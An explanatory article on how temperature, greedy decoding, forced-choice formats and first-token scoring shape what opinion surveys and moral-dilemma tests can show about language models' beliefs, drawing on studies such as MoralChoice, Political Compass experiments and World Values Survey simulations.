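# Greedy decoding, forced-choice answers and what they can show about a language model's beliefs

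## What does a forced-choice test at temperature zero record?

Language models are programs that continue text. Researchers give them opinion polls, moral dilemmas and political questionnaires to find out which positions their answers express. The usual format is a forced choice, in which the prompt lists a few lettered options, the model must pick one, and any other reply counts as invalid. The alternative is an open-ended response, which is free text that a person or another model then has to classify by position. Forced choices are easy to score and to compare with human data. If the experimenter also sets a parameter called temperature to zero, the test yields one letter per question and, in principle, the same letter on every run. Producing that letter from the question takes several steps, two of which discard information.

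Most of the questions come from surveys of people. According to Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Potential and Challenges of Evaluating Attitudes, Opinions, and Values*, most work on models' opinions uses American public opinion polls. Studies of values often borrow from the World Values Survey, which has questioned people in dozens of countries since 1981. Other researchers use the Political Compass Test, which places a respondent on an economic and a social axis. For *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) assembled 680 new moral scenarios with no clear answer, such as "Should I tell a white lie?", and 687 with an obvious one. They put these to 28 models using three prompt templates (the fixed wording around a test item), one of which tells the model to respond solely with A or B.

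In a human survey, many people give one answer each, and the result is the spread of their answers. A single answer from a model has no spread, so any spread would have to come from repeated runs or from the probabilities the model computes before it writes anything.

### From a question to a letter

A model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. Given the text so far, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into next-token probabilities that sum to 1. The model outputs this whole distribution, and a separate rule then chooses one token from it. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) makes this point against the common phrase "predict the next best word".

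The distribution depends first on the input. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) represent this input as a single string containing the instructions, context, question, item and permitted labels. Changing any part of the string can change the probabilities, and Camuffo and colleagues warn against treating the resulting label as deterministic.

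The probability of an answer depends just as much on the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts in many small steps and that stay fixed afterwards. The parameter count is the number of weights. OpenAI's GPT-3 has 175 billion, and the smallest model that Scherrer and colleagues surveyed has 80 million. A checkpoint is a saved set of weights. Checkpoints of the same model saved at different points in training are different functions, so they can return different probabilities for the same question.

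Consider the invented item "Should one tell a white lie to spare a friend?" The options are A (yes) and B (no), and the prompt asks for one letter. Suppose a checkpoint assigns a probability of 0.46 to "A" as the first token of its reply and 0.34 to "B". The remaining 0.20 goes to other openings, such as the "It" of "It depends".

### Temperature, sampling and greedy decoding

Temperature, written T, is a number by which the software divides every logit before applying softmax. The probability of token i is then

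exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where zᵢ is the logit of that token and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. At T = 1 the probabilities stay as they are. On the white-lie item "A" is then 0.46/0.34, or about 1.35, times as probable as "B". Changing the temperature raises this ratio to the power 1/T. At T = 0.5 it becomes 1.83, at T = 0.1 about 20, and at T = 0.01 it exceeds ten trillion. A high temperature works the other way, and at T = 2 the ratio falls to 1.16. The order of the tokens never changes, only the distances between them.

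As the temperature T approaches zero, all the probability goes to the most probable token, even if its lead was narrow. Setting T = 0 would mean dividing by zero, so "temperature zero" means greedy decoding, which picks the most probable next token at every step.

Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities. Aboulalaâ compares this to throwing a dart at a line of length 1, divided into pieces as long as the tokens' probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, which is the longest piece. In 100 runs of the white-lie item, sampling at T = 1 should produce about 46 replies of "A", 34 of "B" and 20 that start some other way, while greedy decoding gives "A" every time.

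*Large Language Model Psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a review of psychological testing on models, describes greedy output as reproducible but liable to hide the range of a model's behaviour. Sampling may show more of that range, but the added variation complicates measurement. The review recommends considering both methods.

Greedy decoding finds the most probable answer when the answer is a single token, such as "A" or "B", but over many tokens, choosing the most probable token at each step may not produce the most probable text. The greedy text is also not typical of the model's sampled output. If the top token has a probability of 0.45 at each of seven steps, a sampled run reproduces the greedy path with probability 0.45⁷, or about once in 270 runs. This matters when the prompt asks for reasoning before the letter, because the letter then depends on one chain of reasoning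 that sampling would hardly ever repeat.

### Two separate losses

The forced-choice format removes the 0.20. Scherrer and colleagues sampled full replies and excluded the invalid ones from the calculation. Others use first-token scoring, in which the model doesn't generate a reply and the researcher reads the answer from the probabilities it assigns to the option letters as the first token.

In *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026) used models to simulate how 2,420 demographic groups in 59 countries would answer the World Values Survey. They scored first tokens to avoid generating every answer many times. For each question they requested the 20 most probable first tokens, excluded any that were not option letters, and rescaled the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. Applied to the white-lie item, this method gives 0.46/0.80 = 0.575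 for "A" and 0.34/0.80 = 0.425 for "B". A reader can't tell from those two figures whether the excluded share was 0.20, 0.02 or 0.90.

The rescaling can make a large difference. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) measured the calibration error of five small models, which is the gap between the probability a model puts on its answers and how often those answers are right. They calculated it with both the raw probability of the chosen letter (0.46 in the example) and the rescaled one (0.575). Across 125 combinations of model, task and prompt, the two errors differed by 0.149 on average. In the most extreme combination, the error was 0.891 with the raw probabilities and 0.066 with the rescaled ones. Calibration doesn't apply to the white-lie item, because it has no right answer, but its raw and rescaled probabilities can still differ, so researchers who report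 "the probability of A" should specify which one they mean.

Greedy decoding discards the 0.34 probability of "B". The results file would contain the same "A" if the model had given 0.97 to "A" and 0.01 to "B". This loss and the loss of hedges can occur separately. Rescaled first-token scoring drops the hedges but keeps "B", at 0.425. An open-ended reply decoded greedily can include a hedge, but it is still only one text. A forced-choice test with greedy decoding loses both the hedges and the probability of "B".

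| Procedure | What it records for the white-lie item |
|---|---|
| Forced choice, greedy decoding | "A" |
| Forced choice, one sampled reply at T = 1 | "A", "B" or an invalid reply, with chances of 0.46, 0.34 and 0.20 |
| Forced choice, many sampled replies, invalid ones excluded | roughly 0.575 for "A" and 0.425 for "B" |
| First-token scoring, raw | 0.46 for "A" and 0.34 for "B" |
| First-token scoring, rescaled | 0.575 for "A" and 0.425 for "B" |

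Here greedy decoding and first-token scoring both give "A", but they can differ. If the single token "It" were more probable than either letter, greedy decoding would begin a hedge, which a strict scorer marks as invalid, while first-token scoring would still return "A". Hedges could also be more probable than "A" in total without changing the greedy answer, because their combined probability, 0.20 here, is split among many openings and greedy decoding compares each opening with the letters separately.

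The most probable answer letter at the first position is often not the one the model goes on to name. *My Answer is C* (2024) reports such mismatches on both survey questions and knowledge tests for instruction-tuned models, which have had further training to follow users' requests. *Look at the Text* (2024) shows how the mismatch affects scores on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam for models. Gemma-7b-Inst scored 30.2 per cent by first-token probability and 50.8 per cent by its written answer. Mistral-7b-Inst-0.2 scored 53.2 and 53.6 per cent, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the model.

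A crude scorer can distort results even more. Karmakar and Chatterjee asked five models to reason before answering a set of four-option science questions, and scored only the first character of each reply. Accuracy averaged 0.142, compared with 0.796 under their other prompts, because the replies opened with words such as "The" or "Let". When they searched the same replies for a final answer, accuracy rose to 0.755. The models were all small, with 3 to 13 billion parameters, and larger current ones may keep to the format better. Still, "the model answered A" can mean at least two things, depending on how researchers score the reply.

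### How researchers decode in practice

Greedy decoding is less common in this literature than its convenience would suggest. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, tabulates 25 studies that evaluate models' values with surveys, and lists how each obtained its answers. By a count of the entries:

- 3 studies used greedy decoding
- 5 worked from logits, the family to which first-token scoring belongs
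- 1 took the ten most probable tokens
- 15 used sampling
- 1 did not specify its method

Seven of the 15 sampling entries carry a question mark, and Libovický remarks that studies often don't specify the details of their sampling. The number of samples ranges from 1 to 100, and seven studies drew only one. Including the three greedy studies, ten of the 25 kept a single answer per prompt.

A single sample is arguably the worst option. It discards the distribution, as greedy decoding does, and it isn't reproducible either. On the white-lie item, it would be "B" about one time in three. The choice of method also matters because greedy and sampled answers led to different conclusions about the same survey in Libovický's experiment.

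The answer format varies much less than the decoding. In 22 of the 25 studies, the model had to give a categorical answer, such as an option or a score. Almost all the studies in this table may therefore lose the 0.20, but researchers keep the 0.34 if they read the logits or draw enough samples.

### "Belief", "value" and "opinion"

Papers in this field define these words differently. Ma and colleagues use "attitude" and "opinion" as synonyms for an agent's evaluation of a particular object, with the model as the agent. On their account, values are the ethical and cultural beliefs that guide behaviour. They concern a whole array of objects and usually change more slowly than the opinions that polls measure. By these definitions, an answer about one white lie would be an opinion, while a general ranking of kindness above honesty would be a value, which a single test item could hardly establish.

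Ye and colleagues also define values as enduring beliefs that guide behaviour, but by a psychological "construct" in a model they mean only a systematic pattern in its responses that psychological tests can measure. They do not posit that the model has subjective experience, and they make no claim about a psychological state behind the pattern.

Scherrer and colleagues give the most exact definition, which is purely statistical. They measure the "beliefs encoded" in a model by what they call the action likelihood, the total probability of all replies that express a preference for a given action. To estimate it for the unclear scenarios, they drew ten replies at temperature 1 for each of six wordings of the question and averaged the results. Because the definition covers whole replies rather than first tokens, a reply that opens with "It depends" and ends by recommending the lie could count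 towards "yes", which would bring part of the 0.20 back into the calculation.

In this usage, the model's "belief" about the white lie is a set of probabilities, and greedy decoding shows only which answer has the highest one. None of these definitions settles whether such a set is a belief in the ordinary sense. Surveys of people rest on the assumption that answers reflect how respondents behave, but Libovický points out that there is no such guarantee for language models.

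## What can such a test show about the effect of a prompt?

A forced choice with greedy decoding works well for testing whether a change in the prompt changed the model's answer, though the answer letter may be a poor guide to what the model does elsewhere.

### Isolating one change

Suppose a researcher gives one checkpoint the white-lie item twice, with the same two options, but adds to the second prompt a sentence saying that the friend is ill. If the answer changes from "A" to "B", the added sentence caused the change, because nothing else differed and greedy decoding adds no randomness. This leaves aside the run-to-run noise of some hosted models.

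Sampling makes this inference harder. At T = 1, two runs of the *same* white-lie prompt give different results about 63 per cent of the time (1 − 0.46² − 0.34² − 0.20², counting all hedges and other openings as one result). Comparing one sampled answer per prompt therefore gives almost no evidence of a prompt effect. The researcher would need many runs of each prompt instead of the one that greedy decoding needs.

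The result reflects the effect of the added words as a whole. They mention illness, but they also make the prompt longer and draw attention to the friend. To attribute the result to the mention of illness in particular, the researcher would have to compare it with the results for other added sentences, such as one saying that the friend is tall.

The method is also practical for very large experiments, because a program can score each answer by matching a letter or label. Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, gave the Political Compass Test to seven open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The test has 62 propositions, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". The respondent answers each with "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" or "strongly agree", with no neutral option. A weighted sum of the answers gives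 a position on two axes, economic (left to right) and social (libertarian to authoritarian), each from −10 to 10.

Bernardelle and colleagues had the models answer as 200,000 invented people, such as a Sri Lankan athletics coach. They then repeated the test with "right leaning authoritarian" or "left leaning libertarian" inserted into every description. They collected more than 260 million answers. Since the description and proposition were otherwise identical, any difference between a model's answers with and without the label is due to the label.

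The right-authoritarian label moved all seven models in the expected direction. Llama-3.1-70B, for example, moved by an average of 4.67 points on the economic axis and 7.18 on the social one. The left-libertarian label was less predictable. It moved three of the four smaller models to the *right* on economics, Qwen2.5-7B by as much as 2.83 points, possibly because "libertarian" often goes with support for free markets. The paired comparison made it easy to see that the label did not always work as intended.

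### The case for a fixed list of answers

Bernardelle and colleagues accept that four options can't capture the full range of political reasoning. They argue that a fixed list lets them compare every model and persona on the same terms, and that free text would take far too long to generate at this scale. They also cite a 2024 study by David Rozado, which found that models lean the same way politically across different questionnaires. That finding is a good reason to trust one questionnaire about as much as another, but a weaker reason to expect the same leanings in free text. Bernardelle and colleagues acknowledge that a change of format can produce different results.

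Bernardelle and colleagues used a stricter version of greedy decoding than usual. At each step the software removed every token that could not continue one of the four permitted answers, and then took the most probable of those left. No persona could have missing answers, so gaps in the data could not distort the comparisons. However, the software returned a position even if the model's most probable reply was a refusal. The researchers say that the decoding procedure partly determines how fine-grained the measured positions are, and they limit their conclusions to constrained answers on this test.

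A forced choice could also create a pattern that wouldn't appear if the model rated each option separately. Saim and Jiang (2026) checked for this in *Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas*. They asked GPT-5.4 to play 50 fictional characters in 500 social situations. In each situation, the model chose between hiding a feeling behind a false display ("surface acting"), changing the feeling itself ("deep acting") and showing it openly ("genuine expression"). The prompt listed the character's personality ratings and asked for a single letter. The choices varied a great deal with the character. The model chose deep acting in 98 per cent of situations as Tuvok from *Star Trek: Voyager*, but in 35 per cent as Ava Coleman from *Abbott Elementary*.

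Saim and Jiang then repeated the whole experiment with a Likert scale, asking the model to rate from 1 to 5 how likely it was to adopt each strategy. They calculated how strongly the characters' personality traits correlated with each strategy under both formats:

| Trait and strategy | Forced choice | Likert rating |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness and deep acting | +0.597 | +0.626 |
| Conscientiousness and genuine expression | −0.570 | −0.516 |
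| Conscientiousness and surface acting | −0.446 | −0.280 |
| Emotional stability and deep acting | +0.522 | +0.503 |
| Agreeableness and surface acting (not significant) | −0.276 | +0.123 |

Every correlation that was statistically significant under forced choice kept its direction in the other format. Some weak correlations changed sign, as the last row shows, so the check supports the main pattern but not every individual correlation. The experiment shows that having to pick one option didn't create the pattern. Because both formats offered the same three ready-made strategies, it can't show what the model would do without that list.

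### Changes that a single letter hides or exaggerates

A greedy answer changes only when a different option becomes the most probable. Suppose a question has two options whose probabilities sum to 1. If a new prompt lowers the probability of "A" from 0.52 to 0.48, the recorded answer switches to "B", which looks like a complete reversal. If the prompt instead lowers it from 0.95 to 0.60, the recorded answer stays "A" and the prompt seems to have had no effect, although this shift is almost nine times as large.

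A researcher who can read the probabilities can avoid this by calculating the log-probability difference:

d = ln p(A) − ln p(B)

For a one-token answer, the log odds d equals the difference between the two letters' logits, because the softmax denominator cancels. The probability of hedges cancels too, so d on the white-lie item is 0.30 with either the raw or the rescaled probabilities. The effect of a prompt is the change in d, but the greedy choice between the two letters depends only on whether d is above or below zero. d is measured in nats, and a change of 1 nat multiplies the odds by about 2.72.

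| Probability of "A" | Greedy answers | Change in probability | Change in d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 to 0.48 | "A", then "B" | −0.04 | −0.16 nats |
| 0.95 to 0.60 | "A", then "A" | −0.35 | −2.54 nats |

The difference between two answers' log-probabilities can mislead when the probabilities are close to 0 or 1. If one answer's probability rises from 0.99 to 0.999, the difference changes by 2.3 nats, but fewer than one sampled reply in 100 would change. It's safer to report the probabilities as well.

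If a provider doesn't reveal probabilities, repeated sampling can estimate them. With 100 replies per prompt at T = 1, the first change would appear as a drop from about 52 replies of "A" to 48, which is well within chance variation. The second would appear as a drop from about 95 to 60, which is very unlikely to be chance. Sampling at T = 0.1 would hide most of the second change, even with a thousand replies per prompt, because it raises a probability of 0.60 to 0.98 and one of 0.95 to practically 1.

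In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) used repeated sampling to separate the two kinds of reversal. They gave models different wordings of two-option dilemmas and took the majority answer to each wording. They called a shift large if the probabilities of the two options changed by at least 0.3 in total, or 0.15 each. By this rule, the move from 0.52 to 0.48 is a reversal with a small shift, and the move from 0.95 to 0.60 is a large shift with no reversal.

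When Hwang and colleagues paraphrased the scenarios, three small models reversed their decisions at similar rates: 18.0 per cent of cases for Llama-3.1-8B, 21.4 for Mistral-7B and 21.5 for Qwen2.5-7B. A count of changed letters would therefore show little difference between them. But reversals with a large shift made up only 3.9 percentage points of Llama's total, compared with 17.1 for Mistral and 17.8 for Qwen. Most of Llama's reversals were near-ties in which a small shift changed the decision, and some may have been sampling noise.

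Changing a prompt's wording can also change the size of an effect without changing its direction. In *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, Fitch (2026) tested Gemma 4-e4b, a small Google model, on pairs of short texts that recommended different words, such as "Agile" and "Waterfall". Fitch ran four versions of each pair, swapping which text came first and which word the newer text recommended, so that any general preference for one of the words cancelled out. The model favoured the first text under all ten prompt wordings, but moving a word's text from second place to first multiplied the odds of that word by about 1.4 under one wording and by 5.9 under another. A researcher who used only one wording could easily have called the effect trivial or large, depending on the wording. The experiment covered one model and 13 word pairs, so other models may vary less or more.

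### Ten wordings of one question

The best-known test of rewording is in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* by Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024). They reviewed 12 earlier studies that had given models the Political Compass Test and found that only three had checked robustness beyond repeating the same prompts. In January 2024 they ran experiments on up to ten models at temperature zero. They reworded the question, varied how strongly the prompt forced a choice, and let models answer in free text.

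The rewording experiment used ten prompt templates with nearly the same meaning, such as "What is your opinion on the following proposition" and the same question with "view" in place of "opinion". The propositions, options and instruction to choose stayed the same. The experiment used the two models that had given the most valid answers, Mistral 7B (version 0.1) and the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5.

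GPT-3.5 scored −1.5 on the economic axis and −1.9 on the social axis when asked how it "perceives" the propositions. When told to state its opinion, it scored −3.2 and −4.4, which is much further left and more libertarian. Mistral moved from (−3.6, −5.2) to (−6.0, −3.5) between two other wordings. Both shifts were larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's chart for the 2020 election. GPT-3.5 agreed with 23 of the 62 propositions under some wordings and disagreed with them under others, and Mistral did so with 14. For example, GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view".

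These results are dated, since the models are from 2023. The published distances are the largest among ten templates, so two templates picked at random would usually lie closer together. Both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart throughout. Greedy answers also cannot show how many of the 23 contradictions were near-ties like the move from 0.52 to 0.48.

Bernardelle and colleagues repeated this kind of check on somewhat newer models, using 20,000 of their personas. Rewording the instruction moved the average position of Llama-3.1-70B by 0.40 points on the economic axis and 0.54 on the social one. For Qwen2.5-72B the shifts were 0.11 and 0.31. These averages can't be compared directly with the figures for GPT-3.5, because opposite changes among thousands of personas partly cancel out. They are more useful for judging the size of other prompt effects. The right-authoritarian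 label moved Llama-3.1-70B more than ten times as far as a typical rewording did. The left-libertarian label moved Mistral-7B by 1.25 points on the social axis, but rewording alone moved it by 1.51. The label's effect on Mistral may well be real under the original wording, but anyone comparing two differently worded studies couldn't tell it apart from the effect of the wording.

### Framing experiments from 2026

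Political questions have no answer key, so inconsistent answers to them can't be marked wrong. In *Framing QA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) used questions from law, finance and medicine that do have one. They tested nine open models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters, using greedy decoding and one answer per prompt. They kept the facts of each case fixed and varied the question. In one case, a person wants to sue a closed branch of a national chain. They asked the models in one prompt whether this is a "courts" question (it is) and in another whether it is a "consumer" question. Other prompts put the same points in the negative or added a suggestive premise.

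On multiple-choice questions, the models were right 55 to 62 per cent of the time when the wording was neutral and 70 to 90 per cent when it named the correct option. Kim and colleagues also calculated strict accuracy, the share of cases in which a model answered every version correctly. It ranged from 1.4 to 35.2 per cent on multiple-choice questions and was 0.0 per cent for all nine models on yes-or-no questions.

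That zero is weaker evidence against the models than it looks. Each case had about 63 yes-or-no versions, and a model that got 95 per cent of them right, with errors scattered at random, would still pass only about 4 per cent of cases. The models' average accuracy on these questions was also 52 to 61 per cent, little better than guessing, and some of the failures may come from difficulty with negation. The multiple-choice results are better evidence, because the models showed some ability on those questions that changes in wording could disrupt. They also suggest that larger models do better. Llama 3.1's strict accuracy was 4.8 per cent with 8 billion parameters and 31.1 per cent with 70 billion. Bernardelle and colleagues found no such consistent advantage for larger models when they reworded the Political Compass Test, so greater stability on factual questions may not carry over to opinions.

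In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) found a much larger effect with sampled answers. They put a life-or-death vote to 82 models, running each prompt 20 times per model at a temperature of 0.1. Anyone who chooses A survives, and anyone who chooses B dies unless about half of all people also choose B. The models chose B in 4.3 per cent of replies when the prompt stressed what happens to the individual, and in 68.8 per cent when it described what happens to everyone if the majority chooses A or B. Both percentages are shares of all replies, including refusals and other invalid ones. The effect varied between model families. The share choosing B rose from 0 to 100 per cent for the Mistral models, but only from 25 to 35 per cent for the DeepSeek models.

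Wang and Zhang call the two prompts logically equivalent, which is nearly true, though the second doesn't cover an exact tie. More importantly, only the first states outright that A is safe, and only the second mentions an outcome in which everyone survives. The experiment shows that the wording as a whole made a large difference, but not which of these changes was responsible. The 20 runs add less evidence than they seem to, because at such a low temperature most of them probably repeat the greedy answer. The breadth of the evidence comes mainly from the number of models.

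The more a rewrite changes the wording, the harder it is to be sure that the meaning stayed the same. Hwang and colleagues also rewrote their dilemmas to stress particular values, and reversals rose to between 36 and 47 per cent. In one of their examples, "a post with harmful ideology" becomes "a contested idea raising an open debate". They treat the facts as unchanged, and the rewrites scored highly on their automated checks for preserving them. Yet a careful human reader might reasonably treat the two posts differently. Swapping "opinion" for "view" is a much smaller change, so the contradictions it produced are harder to attribute to a difference in meaning.

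### From sensitivity to views

A prompt effect shows that a model's answer is sensitive to a particular change in the prompt. Whether this is evidence against the model having a settled view depends on the change. A person with firm opinions about white lies might answer differently on learning that the friend being lied to is ill, but would have no reason to switch from yes to no because the interviewer said "view" instead of "opinion". If a model does switch, a researcher who tried only one of these wordings would report a position that the model's answer to the other contradicts.

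If a model's probability of answering A stays close to 0.50 under every wording, the model is consistently near-indifferent, but greedy decoding will reverse its answer whenever that probability moves across 0.50. Reversals therefore don't show that the model's dispositions are chaotic, though it would still be a mistake to report that such a model believes A. An unchanged answer doesn't prove that a view is firm either, because the probability behind it may have dropped from 0.95 to 0.60.

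Röttger and colleagues recommend making "local" claims instead of "global" ones. In their experiment, a local claim would be that the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 landed at (−3.2, −4.4) when told to state its opinion and pick one of four options. A global claim would be that GPT-3.5 is left-libertarian. The global claim has some support, since the model stayed in that quarter of the chart under all ten templates, but the results don't support a global claim about its exact position there. GPT-3.5 didn't contradict itself on 39 of the 62 propositions. It is more likely to have a settled view on those, but ten near-identical questions with the same four options are a narrow test of whether it does.

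## What does the single most probable answer leave out?

Greedy decoding can't distinguish a near-certain answer from a near-tie. Suppose two models always answer "A" or "B" on the white-lie item, and one gives "A" a probability of 0.51 and the other 0.99. Greedy decoding returns "A" for both, but in 1,000 sampled runs at T = 1, the first model would answer "B" about 490 times and the second about 10 times.

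Adding more questions doesn't correct this. If the first model gives "yes" a probability of 0.51 on each of 100 dilemmas, greedy decoding produces 100 permissive answers, while sampling one answer to each dilemma would produce about 49 strict ones. Random errors partly cancel over many questions, but greedy decoding always chooses the most probable option, so a slight lean repeated across a questionnaire looks like a firm principle.

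One shortcut is to ask the model to write out a percentage for each option. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) compared this with reading the probabilities of the option letters. They gave World Values Survey questions to three open models with 32 to 72 billion parameters and told each model to respond as a typical member of a national group. The two methods disagreed about the most likely answer on 37 per cent of questions.

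The written percentages were closer to real survey results, mainly because they were spread more evenly over the options. Liu and colleagues interpret the written percentages as the model's knowledge of a group's opinions, and the letter probabilities as its behaviour. The letter probabilities describe behaviour only when the reply is a single letter, since a model that writes a longer reply may name a different letter. An even spread can also match survey results by accident. When one model wrote percentages without being told to imitate a country, Mongolia was the second-closest match out of 66 countries and regions. The model had seen almost no Mongolian text, but Mongolian survey answers are spread almost evenly.

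### One path through a longer reply

In free text, greedy decoding can even produce a reply on the less probable side. Suppose a model answering the white-lie question opens with "Yes" with a probability of 0.40 and with "No" with a probability of 0.35. After "Yes", it has many ways to continue, and greedy decoding finds one with a probability of 0.30. After "No", one continuation has a probability of 0.80. The remaining 0.25 is spread across replies that open in various other ways, weigh both sides and then advise honesty.

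- The greedy reply is a "Yes" reply with a probability of 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.12.
- The most probable whole reply is a "No" reply with a probability of 0.35 × 0.80 = 0.28.
- The most probable position is against lying, with a total of 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.60.

Aboulalaâ calls greedy decoding myopic because it picks each word without regard to what can follow. Sampling at T = 1 avoids this problem because the probabilities of the successive draws multiply to exactly the model's probability for the whole reply. About 60 per cent of sampled replies would therefore advise against the lie.

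A more thorough search for the most probable reply wouldn't necessarily help. Beam search keeps several partial texts at each step instead of one, but it often misses the most probable text, according to *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation* (2021). Even the most probable text may be a poor summary of the model. In *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, Eikema and Aziz (2020) drew 1,000 translations per sentence from several translation models. On held-out sentences similar to the training data, the distinct translations in a sample together covered only 16.4 to 57.8 per cent of the probability on average, depending on the language pair. When probability is spread over so many translations, even the most probable one can be very rare.

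Eikema and Aziz also found that sampled translations roughly matched the length of human ones, while beam search usually produced shorter ones. A researcher who saw only the beam-search output might have concluded that the models had learnt to expect short translations. These were small models trained only to translate, and current chat models may concentrate their probability on far fewer replies. The percentages therefore don't apply to chat models, but researchers could still mistake a property of the search for a property of the model. Eikema and Aziz accept that the most probable answer is a sensible choice when the distribution has a sharp peak, as it may in a one-letter forced choice.

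### Certainty and consistency in MoralChoice

Scherrer and colleagues developed a set of measures for MoralChoice, their survey of moral scenarios, that keep the information a single answer loses. The first is the action likelihood, the sum over all replies s that favour action a in scenario x:

p(a | x) = Σ p(s | x)

"A", "I would choose A" and a restatement of the action all count towards the same total. If 7 of 10 valid sampled replies favour the lie, the estimate is 0.7.

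The survey's six question forms came from three templates, each used with the two actions in both orders. One template asked for A or B, another told the model to repeat the chosen action, and the third asked whether it preferred one action to the other. The marginal action likelihood, p̄(a), is the average of the six action likelihoods. The researchers chose to weight the forms equally because nobody knows how often users would phrase a question in each way.

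Entropy measures how evenly the probability is divided between the actions:

H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

With two actions, entropy runs from 0 bits, when the model always chooses the same one, to 1 bit for an even split. For the white-lie item, with its hedges excluded, H = −0.575 log₂ 0.575 − 0.425 log₂ 0.425 = 0.98 bits, which is close to the maximum. The model that gives one action a probability of 0.51 has an entropy of almost exactly 1 bit, and the model that gives it 0.99 has 0.08 bits.

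A high entropy in the averaged answers can arise in two ways. The model may be undecided under every wording, or it may be sure of a different answer under each. Scherrer and colleagues separate these cases with two further measures. QF-E is the average of the entropies calculated within each question form. QF-C, or question-form consistency, compares the probabilities p_z under each form z with the overall average:

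QF-C = 1 − (1/6) Σ KL(p_z ‖ p̄)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log₂(p/q), which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. A QF-C of 1 means the form of the question makes no difference. The entropy of the averaged answers equals QF-E + (1 − QF-C).

Three invented models show what greedy decoding does to these measures:

| Probability of "yes" in the six forms | Entropy of the average | QF-E | QF-C | QF-C from greedy answers |
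|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 in three, 0.49 in three | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.90 in three, 0.10 in three | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |
| 0.80 in all six | 0.72 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The first model is indifferent and almost perfectly consistent, while the second has strong tendencies that reverse when the wording changes. Greedy decoding returns three "yes" and three "no" answers for both, so both look completely inconsistent. It also makes the third model look certain, although one in five of its sampled replies would be "no".

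To check how much their results depended on decoding, Scherrer and colleagues repeated the survey with six of the more uncertain models, three from OpenAI and three from Google, using greedy decoding as well as sampling. They also tried two kinds of beam search on the Google models. The overall pattern of preferred actions stayed the same. QF-E fell to zero under greedy decoding, as it must when every repeat is identical, so all the remaining entropy came from differences between question forms. The check supports using greedy decoding to find which actions a group of models tends to favour, at least when the researcher averages over several wordings, but not to measure how certain a model is. All six models were also small and are now several years old.

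In the main survey, some of the smallest models had high entropy even in scenarios with an obvious answer, such as whether to stop for a pedestrian. Three small OpenAI models were fairly certain within each question form but changed their answers between forms, while small models from Google and the research group BigScience were consistently uncertain. In the ambiguous scenarios, several larger models had an average entropy of about 0.7 bits, which corresponds to a split of roughly 80 to 20 between two answers, and greedy decoding would have shown only the more probable one.

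In *Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios*, a plain-language account of the survey, Shi and Scherrer (2024) take high certainty with high consistency as the sign of a fixed opinion. They think low certainty with high consistency suggests that the model has no strong opinion. They find certainty without consistency hard to interpret, because a model that always picks the first option would show the same pattern.

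The measures depend on how the researchers treat missing answers. If a model gave no valid reply to one form of a scenario, Scherrer and colleagues set its action likelihood to 0.5. A model that never answers would therefore get the same score as one that is perfectly undecided.

### The same survey, greedy and sampled

Libovický tested whether the decoding method changes the conclusions of a values survey. He adapted 143 questions from the World Values Survey and put them to four models in English, German and Czech. One version of each prompt asked for only a number, and the other asked for step-by-step reasoning first. He ran both versions with greedy decoding and with nucleus sampling, which draws only from the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities reach a chosen total, here 0.9. The sampling temperature was 0.7.

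To compare the models with people, Libovický rescaled all answers to run from 0 to 1, squared the difference between the model's answer and the national average, and took the mean over all questions. By this mean squared difference, the United States and Britain are 0.009 apart, and the United States and Iran 0.046. He also calculated the KL divergence between the model's answers and the full spread of human answers. The results for English prompts and US respondents were:

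| Model and prompt | Squared difference, greedy | Squared difference, sampled | KL, greedy | KL, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 8B, direct | 0.098 | 0.073 | 1.71 | 2.99 |
| LLaMA 3 8B, reasoning | 0.088 | 0.059 | 1.68 | 1.47 |
| Mistral 7B, direct | 0.094 | 0.041 | 1.80 | 0.77 |
| Mistral 7B, reasoning | 0.188 | 0.022 | 1.95 | 0.26 |
| EuroLLM 9B, direct | 0.165 | 0.059 | 1.91 | 0.72 |
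| EuroLLM 9B, reasoning | 0.130 | 0.125 | 1.76 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, direct | 0.082 | 0.074 | 1.66 | 1.27 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, reasoning | 0.199 | 0.062 | 1.60 | 1.13 |

When Mistral used reasoning, its greedy answers were about four times as far from the American average as Iranian answers are, but its sampled answers were less than half as far from that average as Iranian answers. Researchers who used only one decoding method could have reached the opposite conclusion from those who used only the other, even with the same weights and questions.

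Sampling reduced the squared difference in all eight rows, although the change was sometimes small. In German, LLaMA 3's direct answers scored 0.084 with either method. Sampling also reduced the KL divergence in seven of the eight rows. (Libovický's commentary describes sampled KL values as often two to three times *higher* than greedy ones, but among these eight rows only LLaMA 3's direct answers moved that way. With German prompts, EuroLLM's reasoned answers and Qwen's direct answers did so too, rising from 0.91 to 1.29 and from 0.82 to 1.13.)

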